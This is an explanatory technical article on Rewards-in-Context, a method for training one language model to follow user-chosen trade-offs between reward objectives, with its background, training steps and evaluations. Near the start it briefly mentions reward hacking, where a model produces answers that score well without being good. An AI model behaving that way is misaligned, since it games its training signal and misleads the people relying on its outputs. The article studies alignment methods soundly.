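# Rewards-in-Context: training one model to follow user-chosen trade-offs between objectives

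## Why one model should serve several trade-offs, and what this used to cost

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) is a method for fine-tuning a language model so that each user can choose how to trade one objective against another, such as helpfulness against harmlessness. Yang, Pan and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Peking University introduced it in *Rewards-in-Context* (ICML 2024). RiC puts the desired scores for an answer in the prompt and uses supervised learning to train a single model to produce answers with those scores. Users can then choose a different trade-off by changing the scores in the prompt, without retraining the model.

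### How a language model learns from human judgements

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, which is not the same as answering a question well. Developers usually begin to close the gap with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): they collect prompts with good answers and train the model further to reproduce those answers. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a prompt x and an example answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, SFT minimises

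L = − Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token, given everything before it. The loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable. It treats every example alike, so a mediocre answer in the data teaches as strongly as an excellent one.

A reward model scores the quality of an answer. People compare two answers to the same prompt x and pick the better one, and developers train a model r to score the preferred answer y₊ above the rejected answer y₋. The loss is −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so reward scores have no natural zero, and two reward models may use quite different ranges.

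Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm, usually one called PPO, makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this recipe to GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT. The usual objective has two parts:

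maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ]

The first part is the reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the SFT model where training began. It grows when the new model assigns high probability to answers that were improbable under the SFT model. Averaged over the new model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives the two usual reasons for the penalty. It discourages reward hacking, in which a model produces answers that score well without being good, and it preserves the model's language ability.

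All this takes a lot of compute. PPO needs four models: the one being trained, a critic that estimates future reward, the frozen starting model and the reward model. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, describe PPO as unstable and hard to tune, and warn that badly chosen settings can make the trained model collapse. These problems matter more when several trade-offs each need a separate training run.

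### Why one averaged score cannot suit everyone

The standard example of conflicting objectives comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which collected separate human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness because the two "often stand in opposition". It found that models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful output. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compares two model responses to a question about how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer ranks higher on helpfulness, while a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

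Helpfulness and harmlessness are only partly opposed. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data and on both. The helpfulness-trained models did best on standard helpfulness tests, but the harmlessness-trained ones did better on adversarial tests that penalise answers that only look helpful. Training one reward model on both objectives still created tension between them inside the model.

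Averaging scores loses information, as this invented example shows. Someone asks how to open a locked door without the key, and two reward models score five possible answers from 0 to 10. The last three columns combine the scores using different weights.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal weights | 80% helpfulness | 80% harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full lock-picking instructions | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | **7.6** | 3.4 |
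| B: outline of the method, with a warning | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| C: how to find a locksmith and prove residence | 4 | 8 | **6.0** | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| D: refusal | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | **7.4** |
| E: vague advice about trying some tools | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Training on the plain average pushes the model towards answer C for everybody, but a school for locksmiths would prefer A and a website for young children would prefer D. Better reward models would not fix this, because the two customers can agree on every score in the table and still want different answers.

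They would agree, though, that C is better than E. C dominates E, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of A, B, C and D dominates another, because switching between any two of them improves one objective and worsens the other. These four form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

Researchers apply the same idea to whole models by plotting each model's average scores over many test prompts. They cannot know where the true front lies, since better data or a better algorithm might move it outwards. They therefore compare empirical fronts, the best sets of outcomes that each method reached in tests.

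Answer B is on the front, but no choice of weights makes it win. When A and C tie, at about 55% weight on helpfulness, both score 5.8 and B scores 5.5. This is a known weakness of weighted sums. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) notes that sweeping through the weights may miss solutions where the front is nonconvex, or bends inwards. A model that alternated between A and C could average 6.5 and 5 on the two objectives, which is better than B's scores, but no individual user would receive the middling answer.

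### One training run per preference

The direct way to serve different users is multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF). A user's priorities become a preference vector w = (w₁, …, w_N), with one non-negative weight for each of N objectives and a total of one. Standard MORLHF replaces the single reward of RLHF with the weighted sum:

maximise E[ w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_N r_N(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ]

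The drift penalty and the training procedure stay the same. Because the weights are set before training starts, the finished model reflects only one choice of w. A user with other priorities needs another model, so M preference vectors take M training runs.

M grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the weights move in steps of 0.1, two objectives give 11 possible vectors, three give 66 and four give 286. A coarser grid would need fewer models, but Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, point out that a small change in preference can change the best solution considerably, so a coarse grid may work badly for users whose preferences fall between its points. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) still calls a separate model for every preference vector "computationally prohibitive" and proposes training one model across many vectors instead.

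### Averaging parameters instead of rewards

Rame and colleagues found a way to cut the number of runs from M to N. Their method, Rewarded Soups, starts from one shared model and runs RLHF once per objective. With two objectives this yields one model specialised in helpfulness, with parameters θ₁, and one specialised in harmlessness, with parameters θ₂. For a user with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the method multiplies every number in the first model by 0.7 and every number in the second by 0.3, and adds them up:

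θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + w_N θ_N

The result is a single ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than either of the models averaged to make it. Serving a new preference requires a new average but no further training.

Because a neural network is a highly nonlinear function of its parameters, an average of two networks could easily be worse than both. Rame and colleagues rely on a property called linear mode connectivity. Under this property, each reward along the straight line between the two sets of parameters should be at least as high as the same weighted average of the two models' own rewards. If one model scores 8 on helpfulness and the other 4, the halfway blend should score at least 6. The fine-tuned models must share a starting point, which keeps them close together; the property fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues treat the property as a working hypothesis,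 which they prove approximately for a simplified case and otherwise test by experiment.

In those experiments, the fronts from Rewarded Soups came close to those from MORLHF. In one test, LLaMA-7B, an openly released language model, summarised text under two reward models. The researchers measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller was better. They call this area the hypervolume, though that term usually refers to the region a front dominates, where larger is better. Rewarded Soups did slightly worse than MORLHF on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

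So averaging loses little, at least on these tasks. But it still requires running full RLHF and storing a separate set of parameters for every objective, and PPO training is unstable. Yang and colleagues built RiC to avoid these problems by training one model, whatever the number of objectives, without reinforcement learning.

### Learning from answers labelled with their scores

The idea that made this possible came from research on robots and games. Imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations, is simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning but normally needs expert demonstrations. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) avoids this need by treating every attempt as a demonstration of how to earn the score it received. Even a clumsy attempt that earns 3 points shows how to earn 3 points. Labelling each attempt with its score lets a system learn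 from all of them by supervised learning, and a user can then ask for a high score.

In each round of their procedure, the system draws a target score, chooses actions based on it, and stores each action with the score it obtained, which may differ from the target. The system then trains on the stored data with supervised learning and raises the range of targets. Schmidhuber, as well as Srivastava and colleagues, proposed closely related algorithms at about the same time. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) classifies the approach as "reinforcement learning via supervised learning".

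Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that a significant gap remained between their method and the best reinforcement learning methods of the time. They also had to design the network so that the requested score would always affect its output. Training covers only scores that occur in the data, so the model has to generalise to meet a request for a higher one.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. It turned each recorded game or robot run into a sequence of states, actions and "returns-to-go", the reward still to come. At test time a user enters the desired total, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the model earns it. On simulated walking and running tasks the method averaged 74.7, where 100 is expert level, against 63.9 for CQL, a leading conventional method. Its results on Atari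 games were less even, and in Qbert it scored 15.4 to CQL's 104.2.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the score label adds anything beyond filtering. They trained a model to imitate only the best-scoring part of the data. When data was plentiful, this could match or beat other methods that learn from recorded data, so for a single objective, much of the benefit may come from picking good examples. Labels seem more useful with several objectives because they keep the whole range of behaviour available for later requests, whereas a filter fixes one standard of "good" in advance.

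*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to language. Quark generates text, scores it, sorts the samples into equal-sized groups by score, and puts a marker for the group in front of each sample. It then trains on the samples with the ordinary language-modelling loss plus a KL penalty, and uses the top marker to generate the next batch. In a toxicity test, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 52% of prompts. PPO reduced this to 4.4% and Quark to 3.5%.

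Hu and colleagues replaced the markers with a number. They had a reward model score about 100,000 answers, rescaled the scores to centre on zero, and wrote each score into the prompt before the answer. This "conditional alignment" needed around 9% of PPO's computing resources. With GPT-4 as judge, it averaged 7.06 over two sets of questions, compared with 7.02 for PPO and 6.45 for plain SFT. Most training answers scored between −2.5 and 2.5, but Hu and colleagues found that requesting a score of 5.0 at test time worked better, so the model could make some use of a request near or beyond the edge of its data. Their method still handled only one reward.

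### SteerLM, the closest ancestor

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already put several scores into the prompt in *SteerLM*. They trained a model to predict seven attributes of an answer, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, each as a whole number from 0 to 9. They used this predictor to label large collections of conversations, then fine-tuned a language model to write answers given the prompt and the labels. Next, they generated new answers from this model with quality set to 9, scored them with the predictor, and fine-tuned again on the results. Users could set the attributes themselves. A game developer, for example, might want a deliberately rude character, which a model trained only towards high reward cannot easily produce.

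The method had a weakness that is also relevant to RiC. As *HelpSteer2* (2024) observes, nothing in the original SteerLM explicitly forces an answer to have the requested attributes; the model only learns which answers tended to go with which labels. SteerLM 2.0 added another training loss to make answers match the requested attributes more closely. Researchers still use the original version as a baseline, for example in *Steerable by Design* (2026).

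Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RiC resembles SteerLM but claim three differences. They base these claims on the methods' designs and did not test RiC against SteerLM. The most substantial difference is that SteerLM does not consider trade-offs between rewards or try to reach a Pareto front. It lets users choose settings but does not determine which combinations are achievable or worth asking for. RiC adds a formula that turns a preference vector into target scores.

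Yang and colleagues also argue that SteerLM's small set of whole numbers may limit a model's ability to generalise to rewards higher than those it has seen. RiC uses a finer, though still finite, scale of rescaled scores with one decimal place. How much the extra resolution helps is an open question.

Finally, Rewards-in-Context contrasts how the two methods generate answers for the model's own further training. It says that SteerLM reuses the prompts and rewards already in its data, while RiC requests combinations of scores near the Pareto front. This is slightly unfair to SteerLM, which does select for top quality at that stage. But SteerLM takes the other attributes in whatever combinations the data contains and does not try to raise several objectives together.

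## Training and using a model with RiC, step by step

RiC trains a model first on existing answers (the offline stage) and then on answers that the model writes itself (the online stage). When someone uses the finished model, a formula converts their preference vector into target rewards, which are included in the prompt. The main example below is Yang and colleagues' experiment in trading harmlessness against helpfulness, which started from Llama-2 7B, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters.

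### Offline training

The starting material is a set of prompts with answers, here the roughly 160,000 in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. RiC does not need to know which answers people preferred, because the reward models supply all the labels. The steps are:

1. Score every prompt and answer with each of the N reward models.
2. Normalise each reward by subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of 0 then means average for this dataset and 1 means one standard deviation better, whatever range the reward model originally used.
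3. Round the scores to one decimal place and write them at the end of the prompt, each after a short text marker that identifies the reward. If an answer scored 1.3 on harmlessness and −0.4 on helpfulness, its prompt now ends with the harmlessness marker, 1.3, the helpfulness marker and −0.4.
4. Run ordinary SFT on the relabelled data.

The loss is

L = − Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, r₁(x, y), …, r_N(x, y), y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

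This is the SFT loss with the scores added to the model's input for predicting the next token. The reward models compute the scores before training begins, so they take up no memory during it.

RiC trains on both good and bad answers. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, note that a model trained this way may need to be larger than one that imitates only the top-scoring data, because it has to learn a range of behaviours instead of one. With several rewards, though, filtering on any one of them would discard useful examples, because an answer that scores poorly on helpfulness may be among the best on harmlessness.

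Yang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps with eight examples per step, a total of 160,000 examples. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, and loaded the model in 8-bit precision to save memory. YangRui2015 reports in *RiC*, the paper's code repository, "notable performance differences" between 8-bit and 16-bit models, particularly on summarisation. The original code also left out the token that marks the end of an answer, so models sometimes failed to stop. This was fixed in November 2024, but results reproduced with the newer code may differ from the published ones.

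Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *UC-MOA* that writing scores as numerals relies on numerical reasoning, at which language models are often weak. Their method instead builds a library of formulas for combining the rewards, with one formula for each kind of user, and labels each answer with a symbol for the formula that ranks it highest. This avoids numerals but limits users to the formulas in the library. RiC models do make some use of the numerals. When Yang and colleagues trained with a single reward, answers earned higher scores when higher scores were requested, but this doesn't show how well a model can tell 1.3 from 1.5.

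### What a perfectly trained model would do

Bayes' rule shows what the offline loss aims at. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the probability of answer y to prompt x, given target rewards R, would be

P(y | x, R) = P_data(y | x) · P(R | x, y) / P(R | x)

Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for single actions and a single reward, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it for several rewards. A reward model always assigns the same score to the same answer, so P(R | x, y) is 1 if the answer is labeled R and 0 otherwise. The ideal model therefore samples from the answers in the data labeled exactly R, in proportion to how common they are.

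Suppose the data held equal numbers of the five answers about the locked door from the earlier table. A request for 4 on helpfulness and 8 on harmlessness would produce answer C, the advice to find a locksmith. A request for 9 on both would match none of the answers, so the formula would divide by zero. A real model would still write something by generalising from other prompts and scores, but the formula doesn't determine what it would write.

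### Online rounds near the Pareto front

Requests for high scores on several rewards are the ones users will most want to make, and the ones the data covers worst. In HH-RLHF, most answers cluster around the average on both rewards and few lie near the front. The online stage adds answers in that region. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 prompts from the training set. Set every target to its maximum except one, and draw the remaining target at random from its range. With two rewards, a prompt might request 4.0 on harmlessness and 1.7 on helpfulness.
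2. Let the model answer each prompt.
3. Score the answers and replace the requested scores with the earned ones. If the answer to that request earned only 1.2 and 0.9, those two numbers go into its prompt.
4. Filter the answers with multi-objective rejection sampling (MORS).
5. Add some of the original data, half as many samples as the online ones and also filtered by MORS, and fine-tune for another 4,000 steps at a lower learning rate.

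To get the maximum in step 1, Yang and colleagues draw 50,000 numbers from a normal distribution and take the largest and smallest, which are usually around 4 and −4. They don't use the dataset's own maximum, which one extreme score could distort.

MORS drops an answer only if it falls at or below the threshold on every reward. The thresholds are the 0.7 quantiles, so 30% of answers exceed each one. If two rewards were independent, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of answers would fall at or below both thresholds, and MORS would keep the other 51%. It would keep 30% if the same answers exceeded both thresholds, and 60% if no answer exceeded both. With three independent rewards, it would keep 66%.

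MORS removes only answers that miss the threshold on every objective, a weaker test than being on the Pareto front. With thresholds of 5 for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness, it would remove answer E, the vague advice that C dominates, from the locked-door table and keep the other four. But it would also keep an answer scoring 6 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, although A scores higher on both.

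Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the online stage by removing them and comparing the resulting fronts. Offline training alone gave a considerable front. Fine-tuning on the new answers, even without filtering, brought most of the further gain, and filtering them with MORS added a little more. Mixing in original data brought no clear gain, and they call it optional, though they suggest it may keep the model from drifting too far from its offline state.

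Offline training took 54 GPU hours, and each online round added about 50. At the offline rate, a round's 4,000 training steps should take only about 11 GPU hours, so generating and scoring answers probably takes up most of the round. Yang and colleagues ran two online rounds for harmlessness against helpfulness and for one pair of summarisation rewards. They found offline training sufficient for the other tasks.

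### From a preference vector to target rewards

A user who puts 70% of the weight on harmlessness and 30% on helpfulness has not yet said which scores to request. The obvious solution is a linear rule, which places each target as far along its range as the weight indicates:

Rᵢ = rᵢ_min + wᵢ (rᵢ_max − rᵢ_min)

If rewards run from −4 to 4, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give targets of 1.6 and −1.6. Equal weights give targets of 0, the dataset's average, so a user who cares equally about two objectives ends up requesting an average answer on both. With more objectives, equal weights give even lower targets. For three objectives, each target is −1.3, which is below average.

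Yang and colleagues derive a better rule from an optimisation problem. Let zᵢ be the score obtained on objective i, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best. The user wants the largest weighted sum of these scores, but the objectives conflict, so not every zᵢ can be 1. In its simplest form the problem is

maximise w₁z₁ + … + w_N z_N, subject to z₁ᵖ + … + z_Nᵖ ≤ 1

The constraint stands in for the Pareto front, and the number p, which must exceed 1, sets its shape. For two objectives, p = 2 gives a quarter circle. Larger values push the curve outwards towards the corner where both scores are 1, which represents a milder conflict. The full version can also rescale the curve along each axis by replacing zᵢ with λᵢzᵢ, where λᵢ is at least 1, and it requires that an objective with more weight never gets a lower score than one with less.

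Raising any zᵢ that has positive weight increases the sum, so the best point lies on the curve itself. To find it, introduce a multiplier u for the constraint and set the derivative of Σ wᵢzᵢ − u(Σ zᵢᵖ − 1) with respect to each zᵢ to zero. This gives wᵢ = u p zᵢᵖ⁻¹, which makes zᵢ proportional to wᵢ^(1/(p−1)). Scaling the values so that they lie on the curve gives

zᵢ = wᵢ^(1/(p−1)) / ( Σⱼ wⱼ^(p/(p−1)) )^(1/p)

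A larger weight always gives a larger zᵢ, so the formula always meets the ordering requirement. For p = 2, the formula reduces to zᵢ = wᵢ / √(w₁² + … + w_N²). This is the main part of Theorem 3.1 in the RiC paper, which also covers other values of λᵢ.

A target reward is a request, however, and zᵢ is a result. To get from one to the other, Yang and colleagues assume that the obtained score rises in a straight line with the requested one. The preference-to-reward mapping is then

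Rᵢ = rᵢ_min + zᵢ (rᵢ_max − rᵢ_min)

When p is infinite, the constraint says only that each λᵢzᵢ must be at most 1, and the solution is zᵢ = 1/λᵢ. With every λᵢ equal to 1, all targets sit at their maximum and the user's preferences have no effect. Yang and colleagues restore the effect by hand. They keep λᵢ = 1 for any objective with at least an equal share of the weight, 1/N, and set λᵢ = 1/(Nwᵢ) for the rest. The result is

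zᵢ = 1 if wᵢ ≥ 1/N, and zᵢ = Nwᵢ otherwise

An objective whose weight is at least an equal share of the total gets the maximum target. Below that share, the target falls in proportion to the weight. The table compares the rules for rewards from −4 to 4.

| Preference vector | Linear rule | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4.0, −4.0 | 4.0, −4.0 | 4.0, −4.0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1.6, −1.6 | 3.35, −0.85 | 4.0, 0.8 |
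| (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0 | 1.66, 1.66 | 4.0, 4.0 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | −1.3, −1.3, −1.3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 |

We can check the second row for p = 2 by dividing 0.7 and 0.3 by √(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.762, which gives z values of about 0.919 and 0.394. We then multiply each by 8, the width of the range, and subtract 4.

The rules agree when a user cares about only one objective, and differ most when the weights are equal. On both the assistant and the summarisation task, Yang and colleagues found that p = 2 and p = ∞ produced very similar fronts and that both beat the linear rule. They use p = ∞ because it is simpler. The two rules may still map the same preference vector to different points along the curve, so they are not necessarily interchangeable for an individual user.

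### Whether the model can reach its targets

Theorem 3.1 solves an idealised problem, and applying it to a real model takes strong assumptions. The single-reward test supports the assumption that higher requests earn higher scores, but not that the relation is linear. The mapping also assumes that each obtained score depends only on its own target and that only the constraint links the objectives. Real rewards interact in other ways, and RiC produced no clear front when Yang and colleagues tried pairs of positively correlated rewards. They also chose the shape of the constraint instead of estimating it from data. Their rule for p = ∞ is a heuristic, since the theorem gives a solution for any suitable λᵢ and doesn't justify their particular choice. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the mapping than the theorem is.

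Whether a model can earn the scores it is asked for is a separate question. For a single reward, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average gap between the requested and the achieved total is at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here H is the number of steps, ε is the largest chance that an action has an unexpected result, and α is a lower bound on how often the process that produced the data earns the requested total. The bound assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and it requires the target to decrease as reward is received.

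Text generation suits this result well in most respects. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and a fixed reward model always gives that text the same score, so ε is zero. A reward for a whole conversation would be harder, because nobody can predict the user's replies. An answer is scored only when it is complete, so the target score can stay the same throughout. When ε is zero, the gap disappears as long as α is above zero, which means the data must contain answers with the requested scores.

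RiC's targets may not meet that last condition. If normalised scores followed a normal distribution, about one answer in 30,000 would reach 4 on a given reward. If two such rewards were also independent, about one in a billion would reach 4 on both, and HH-RLHF has only 160,000 prompts. The p = ∞ rule nevertheless sets both targets to 4.0 for a user with equal weights. This pushes the answer toward higher scores on both rewards, but it will normally fall short of the targets. Rarity matters even when the data contains the requested score, because with limited data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the loss from imperfect training grows in proportion to 1/α.

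They also showed the problem in a simulation where a point moves around a plane and the training data comes from a random walk. In one version, the point gained 1 for each step inside a central goal and lost 1 for each step in a ring around it, so almost no recorded path had a positive total. Models trained on score-labelled paths never learned to get a positive total. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, the data covered a range of good scores and the same methods did well. The failure may be milder in RiC, because a pretrained language model has far more general knowledge than these small networks, but the experiment shows why the online stage matters. New answers can extend the range of scores in the data, as long as the model sometimes writes one that scores better than the existing ones.

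Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, address a related limit, which is that a model given a target score cannot combine the best parts of different runs. In their example, three recorded runs earn 80, 81 and 75. A model that aims for 81 repeats the best run, even though combining steps from different runs would earn more. They instead reset the target at every step to the highest score that any recorded run went on to earn from the same situation. They prove that this does at least as well as the standard approach.

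The remedy does not carry over directly to RiC. The situation here is the whole text so far, so once two answers differ by a word, they never return to the same situation, and there is no shared point at which to switch from one to the other. Fitting the targets to each prompt could still help. RiC sets the same targets for a recipe request as for a question about forging documents, even though a fully helpful and harmless answer exists for the first and probably not for the second. Prompt-specific targets would require estimating the whole Pareto front for each prompt, because with several rewards there is no single best score to look up. Yang and colleagues name "more context-dependent inference-time adaptations" as future work.

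## Testing whether the control works

A RiC model can score well on average and still give users little control, or follow every request while writing bad answers. An evaluator needs several checks because both failures can't be detected with a single number. The first check is of the objectives rather than the model.

### Whether the objectives conflict

If two rewards rise and fall together, there is little to trade off. Yang and colleagues tested two such pairs. The first was two versions of a reward model, trained on very similar data, whose scores on HH-RLHF had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 (1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none). The second was the length in characters and the reading level of Reddit summaries, which had a correlation of 0.35. RiC produced no clear front for either pair. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model learned the correlation, concentrated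 on one reward and ignored the other.

This would not be a failure if the two rewards were perfectly correlated, since the ideal front would then be a single point, but their correlation is only 0.35. A short summary can use difficult words and a long one easy words, and a user could reasonably ask for either.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park used a check that an evaluator can run before training RiC. They had an SFT model answer test prompts and counted how often two reward models agreed on which of two answers was better. Chance would give 50% agreement, and lower values mean conflict. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers agreed on 26% of pairs, and the humour and helpfulness scorers on 38%. For Reddit summaries, the scorers for quality and for faithfulness to the post agreed on 44%, which leaves much less to trade off. When they used a different quality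 scorer, with almost the same agreement, their own method gave nearly identical answers for every preference vector, and even separate MORLHF runs spread out only slightly.

Yang and colleagues had nevertheless reported a strong front for RiC on that same pair of scorers. Weak conflict between two scorers on one SFT model's answers is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't rule out a trade-off across the wider range of answers a model could write.

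### How good the front is

The next step is to compare the model's front with those of other methods. Yang and colleagues did this with Llama-2 7B on the HH-RLHF conversations and on 14,900 Reddit posts with summaries. For each preference vector, the model answered 2,000 test prompts, and its average scores gave one point on a plot. They varied the weights in steps of 0.1 for RiC and Rewarded Soups, but tested MORLHF, which takes more compute, at only five settings.

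RiC's Pareto front lay outside those of both rival methods when helpfulness was traded off against either harmlessness or humour. Its lead was larger on summaries, where the objectives were human preference and faithfulness. On both tasks, RiC also beat MODPO, which uses human comparisons to train a separate model for each preference vector.

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the base model writes faithful summaries that the preference scorers dislike, and that SFT raises the preference scores but lowers faithfulness because the model forgets some of what it could do before. On this account, MORLHF and Rewarded Soups both start from the SFT model and struggle to recover the lost faithfulness, whereas RiC starts from the base model. If this is right, part of RiC's lead comes from its starting point and not from the score labels. Running MORLHF from the base model would help separate the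 two effects, but all of the paper's MORLHF runs began with SFT.

In a test of harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together, RiC gave the most balanced scores at equal weights, the only setting at which MORLHF was run. RiC also had a better front than Rewarded Soups over 13 preference vectors. In a separate test of harmlessness against helpfulness with models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, RiC worked at every size, and larger models generally did better.

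The method also works for images. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, on about 120,000 captioned images, using one score for beauty and another for how small the file becomes under JPEG compression. Images with more detail tend to look better but compress less well. On 1,000 test captions, changing the weights moved the images along this trade-off, and RiC could beat the original model on both scores. They did not compare RiC with rival methods on images.

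Plots are hard to compare when fronts cross, so later papers report the hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area covered by the rectangles that stretch from a fixed reference point to each point on the front, counting overlaps once. For a reference point of (0, 0) and a front with points (4, 1) and (2, 3), the rectangles have areas of 4 and 6 and share an area of 2, so the hypervolume is 8. With a reference point of (−1, −1), the same front has a hypervolume of 16, so results from papers that use different reference points are not comparable. Even within a paper, a method tested at more settings has an advantage, because extra points can add area but never remove it.

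Two papers from 2026 retested RiC on Llama-2 7B. Each proposes a competing method that trains a single model with reinforcement learning. He, Yang and colleagues propose MOC in *One Model for All*, and Lee and colleagues propose MAESTRO. Both papers' results for the other methods are probably more neutral than the results for their own.

| Hypervolume (larger is better) | RiC | Rewarded Soups | MORLHF | New method |
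|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, HH-RLHF, harmless–helpful | 9.26 | 8.91 | 9.05 | 10.22 |
| He and colleagues, HH-RLHF, humour–helpful | 6.69 | 6.10 | 6.77 | 14.18 |
| Lee and colleagues, BeaverTails, harmless–helpful | 6.60 | 8.79 | – | 10.59 |
| Lee and colleagues, BeaverTails, humour–helpful | 4.55 | 5.54 | – | 8.87 |
| Lee and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 1.32 | 0.92 | – | 1.48 |

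On HH-RLHF, the retest supports the original claim for the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, but RiC leads MORLHF by only 2% and Rewarded Soups by 4%. When humour is one of the objectives, MORLHF is slightly ahead, even though it has five settings and RiC has eleven.

The order reverses on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful questions, where RiC's hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness is 25% below that of Rewarded Soups. The figures are averages over five random seeds, and the gap is about ten times RiC's variation between seeds. RiC may do worse here because Lee and colleagues kept its published step counts. The number of offline steps that covers HH-RLHF once covers the 30,000 training prompts of BeaverTails more than five times, so the model may have begun to memorise them.

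On summaries, RiC again beats Rewarded Soups on hypervolume, but the two nearly tie on another measure. When Lee and colleagues weighted each output's scores by the preference vector that produced it and averaged the results, RiC got 0.331 and Rewarded Soups 0.329. The two measures can disagree because hypervolume ignores which preference vector produced which point, so a model can score well on it without giving good outcomes to the users who asked for them.

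Llama-2 dates from 2023, and there is less evidence on newer models. He and colleagues tested MOC on Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but for HH-RLHF they ran RiC only on Llama-2. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) compares methods on four other base models, including Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On all four, RiC scored higher than MODPO on helpfulness, humour and harmlessness, and lower than one version of the paper's new method.

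*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) tests RiC on five objectives at once. Across three preference vectors, RiC's helpfulness score ranged from 67.7 to 71.5 and its verbosity score from 43.8 to 49.9. RiC scored lower on average than the paper's new method but higher on a few objectives.

### Whether the outputs follow the preferences

More weight on humour should give funnier answers. He et al. test this with Kendall's tau, which is calculated from every pair of preference vectors. A pair is in the right order if the vector with more weight on humour gives the funnier output. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Perfect order gives 1, no relation gives about 0, and a complete reversal gives −1. Eleven preference vectors make 55 pairs, so if six are in the wrong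 order, tau is (49 − 6) / 55 = 0.78.

RiC got exactly that for humour against helpfulness, and 0.91 for harmlessness against helpfulness. Rewarded Soups got 1.00 and 0.96, while MOC and MORLHF got 1.00 on both. MORLHF had an easier test, since five settings make only ten pairs. Weights between the grid steps seem no harder for RiC, since its tau averaged 0.85 on groups of randomly drawn weights, the same as on the regular grid.

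Because He et al. order the outputs by the balance between the two scores, an output can get worse on both objectives without lowering tau. Tau also ignores the distance between outputs, so a model whose answers hardly change can get a perfect 1. An evaluator should therefore measure the spread as well. RiC did better on this measure than the older methods. For harmlessness against helpfulness, the average distance between its outputs was 1.36, compared with 1.11 for MORLHF and 1.02 for Rewarded Soups.

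Control was much weaker with three objectives. This time He and colleagues compared each weight directly with the score on that objective, over 11 preference vectors. RiC's tau averaged 0.33 and MOC's 0.66, and none of RiC's three values differed significantly from zero.

The preference-to-reward mapping may be part of the cause. Under the default p = ∞ rule, every weight of one third or more gets the maximum target. Six of the 11 test vectors would then have the same harmlessness target, although their harmlessness weights range from 0.33 to 1.

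The same rule could explain an odd result in *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used RiC on Qwen3 4B as a baseline. For harmlessness against humour, RiC scored remarkably well at weights of 0.5 and 0.6, but its curve then turned back inwards. The paper reports that raising a weight sometimes lowered the score it was supposed to raise.

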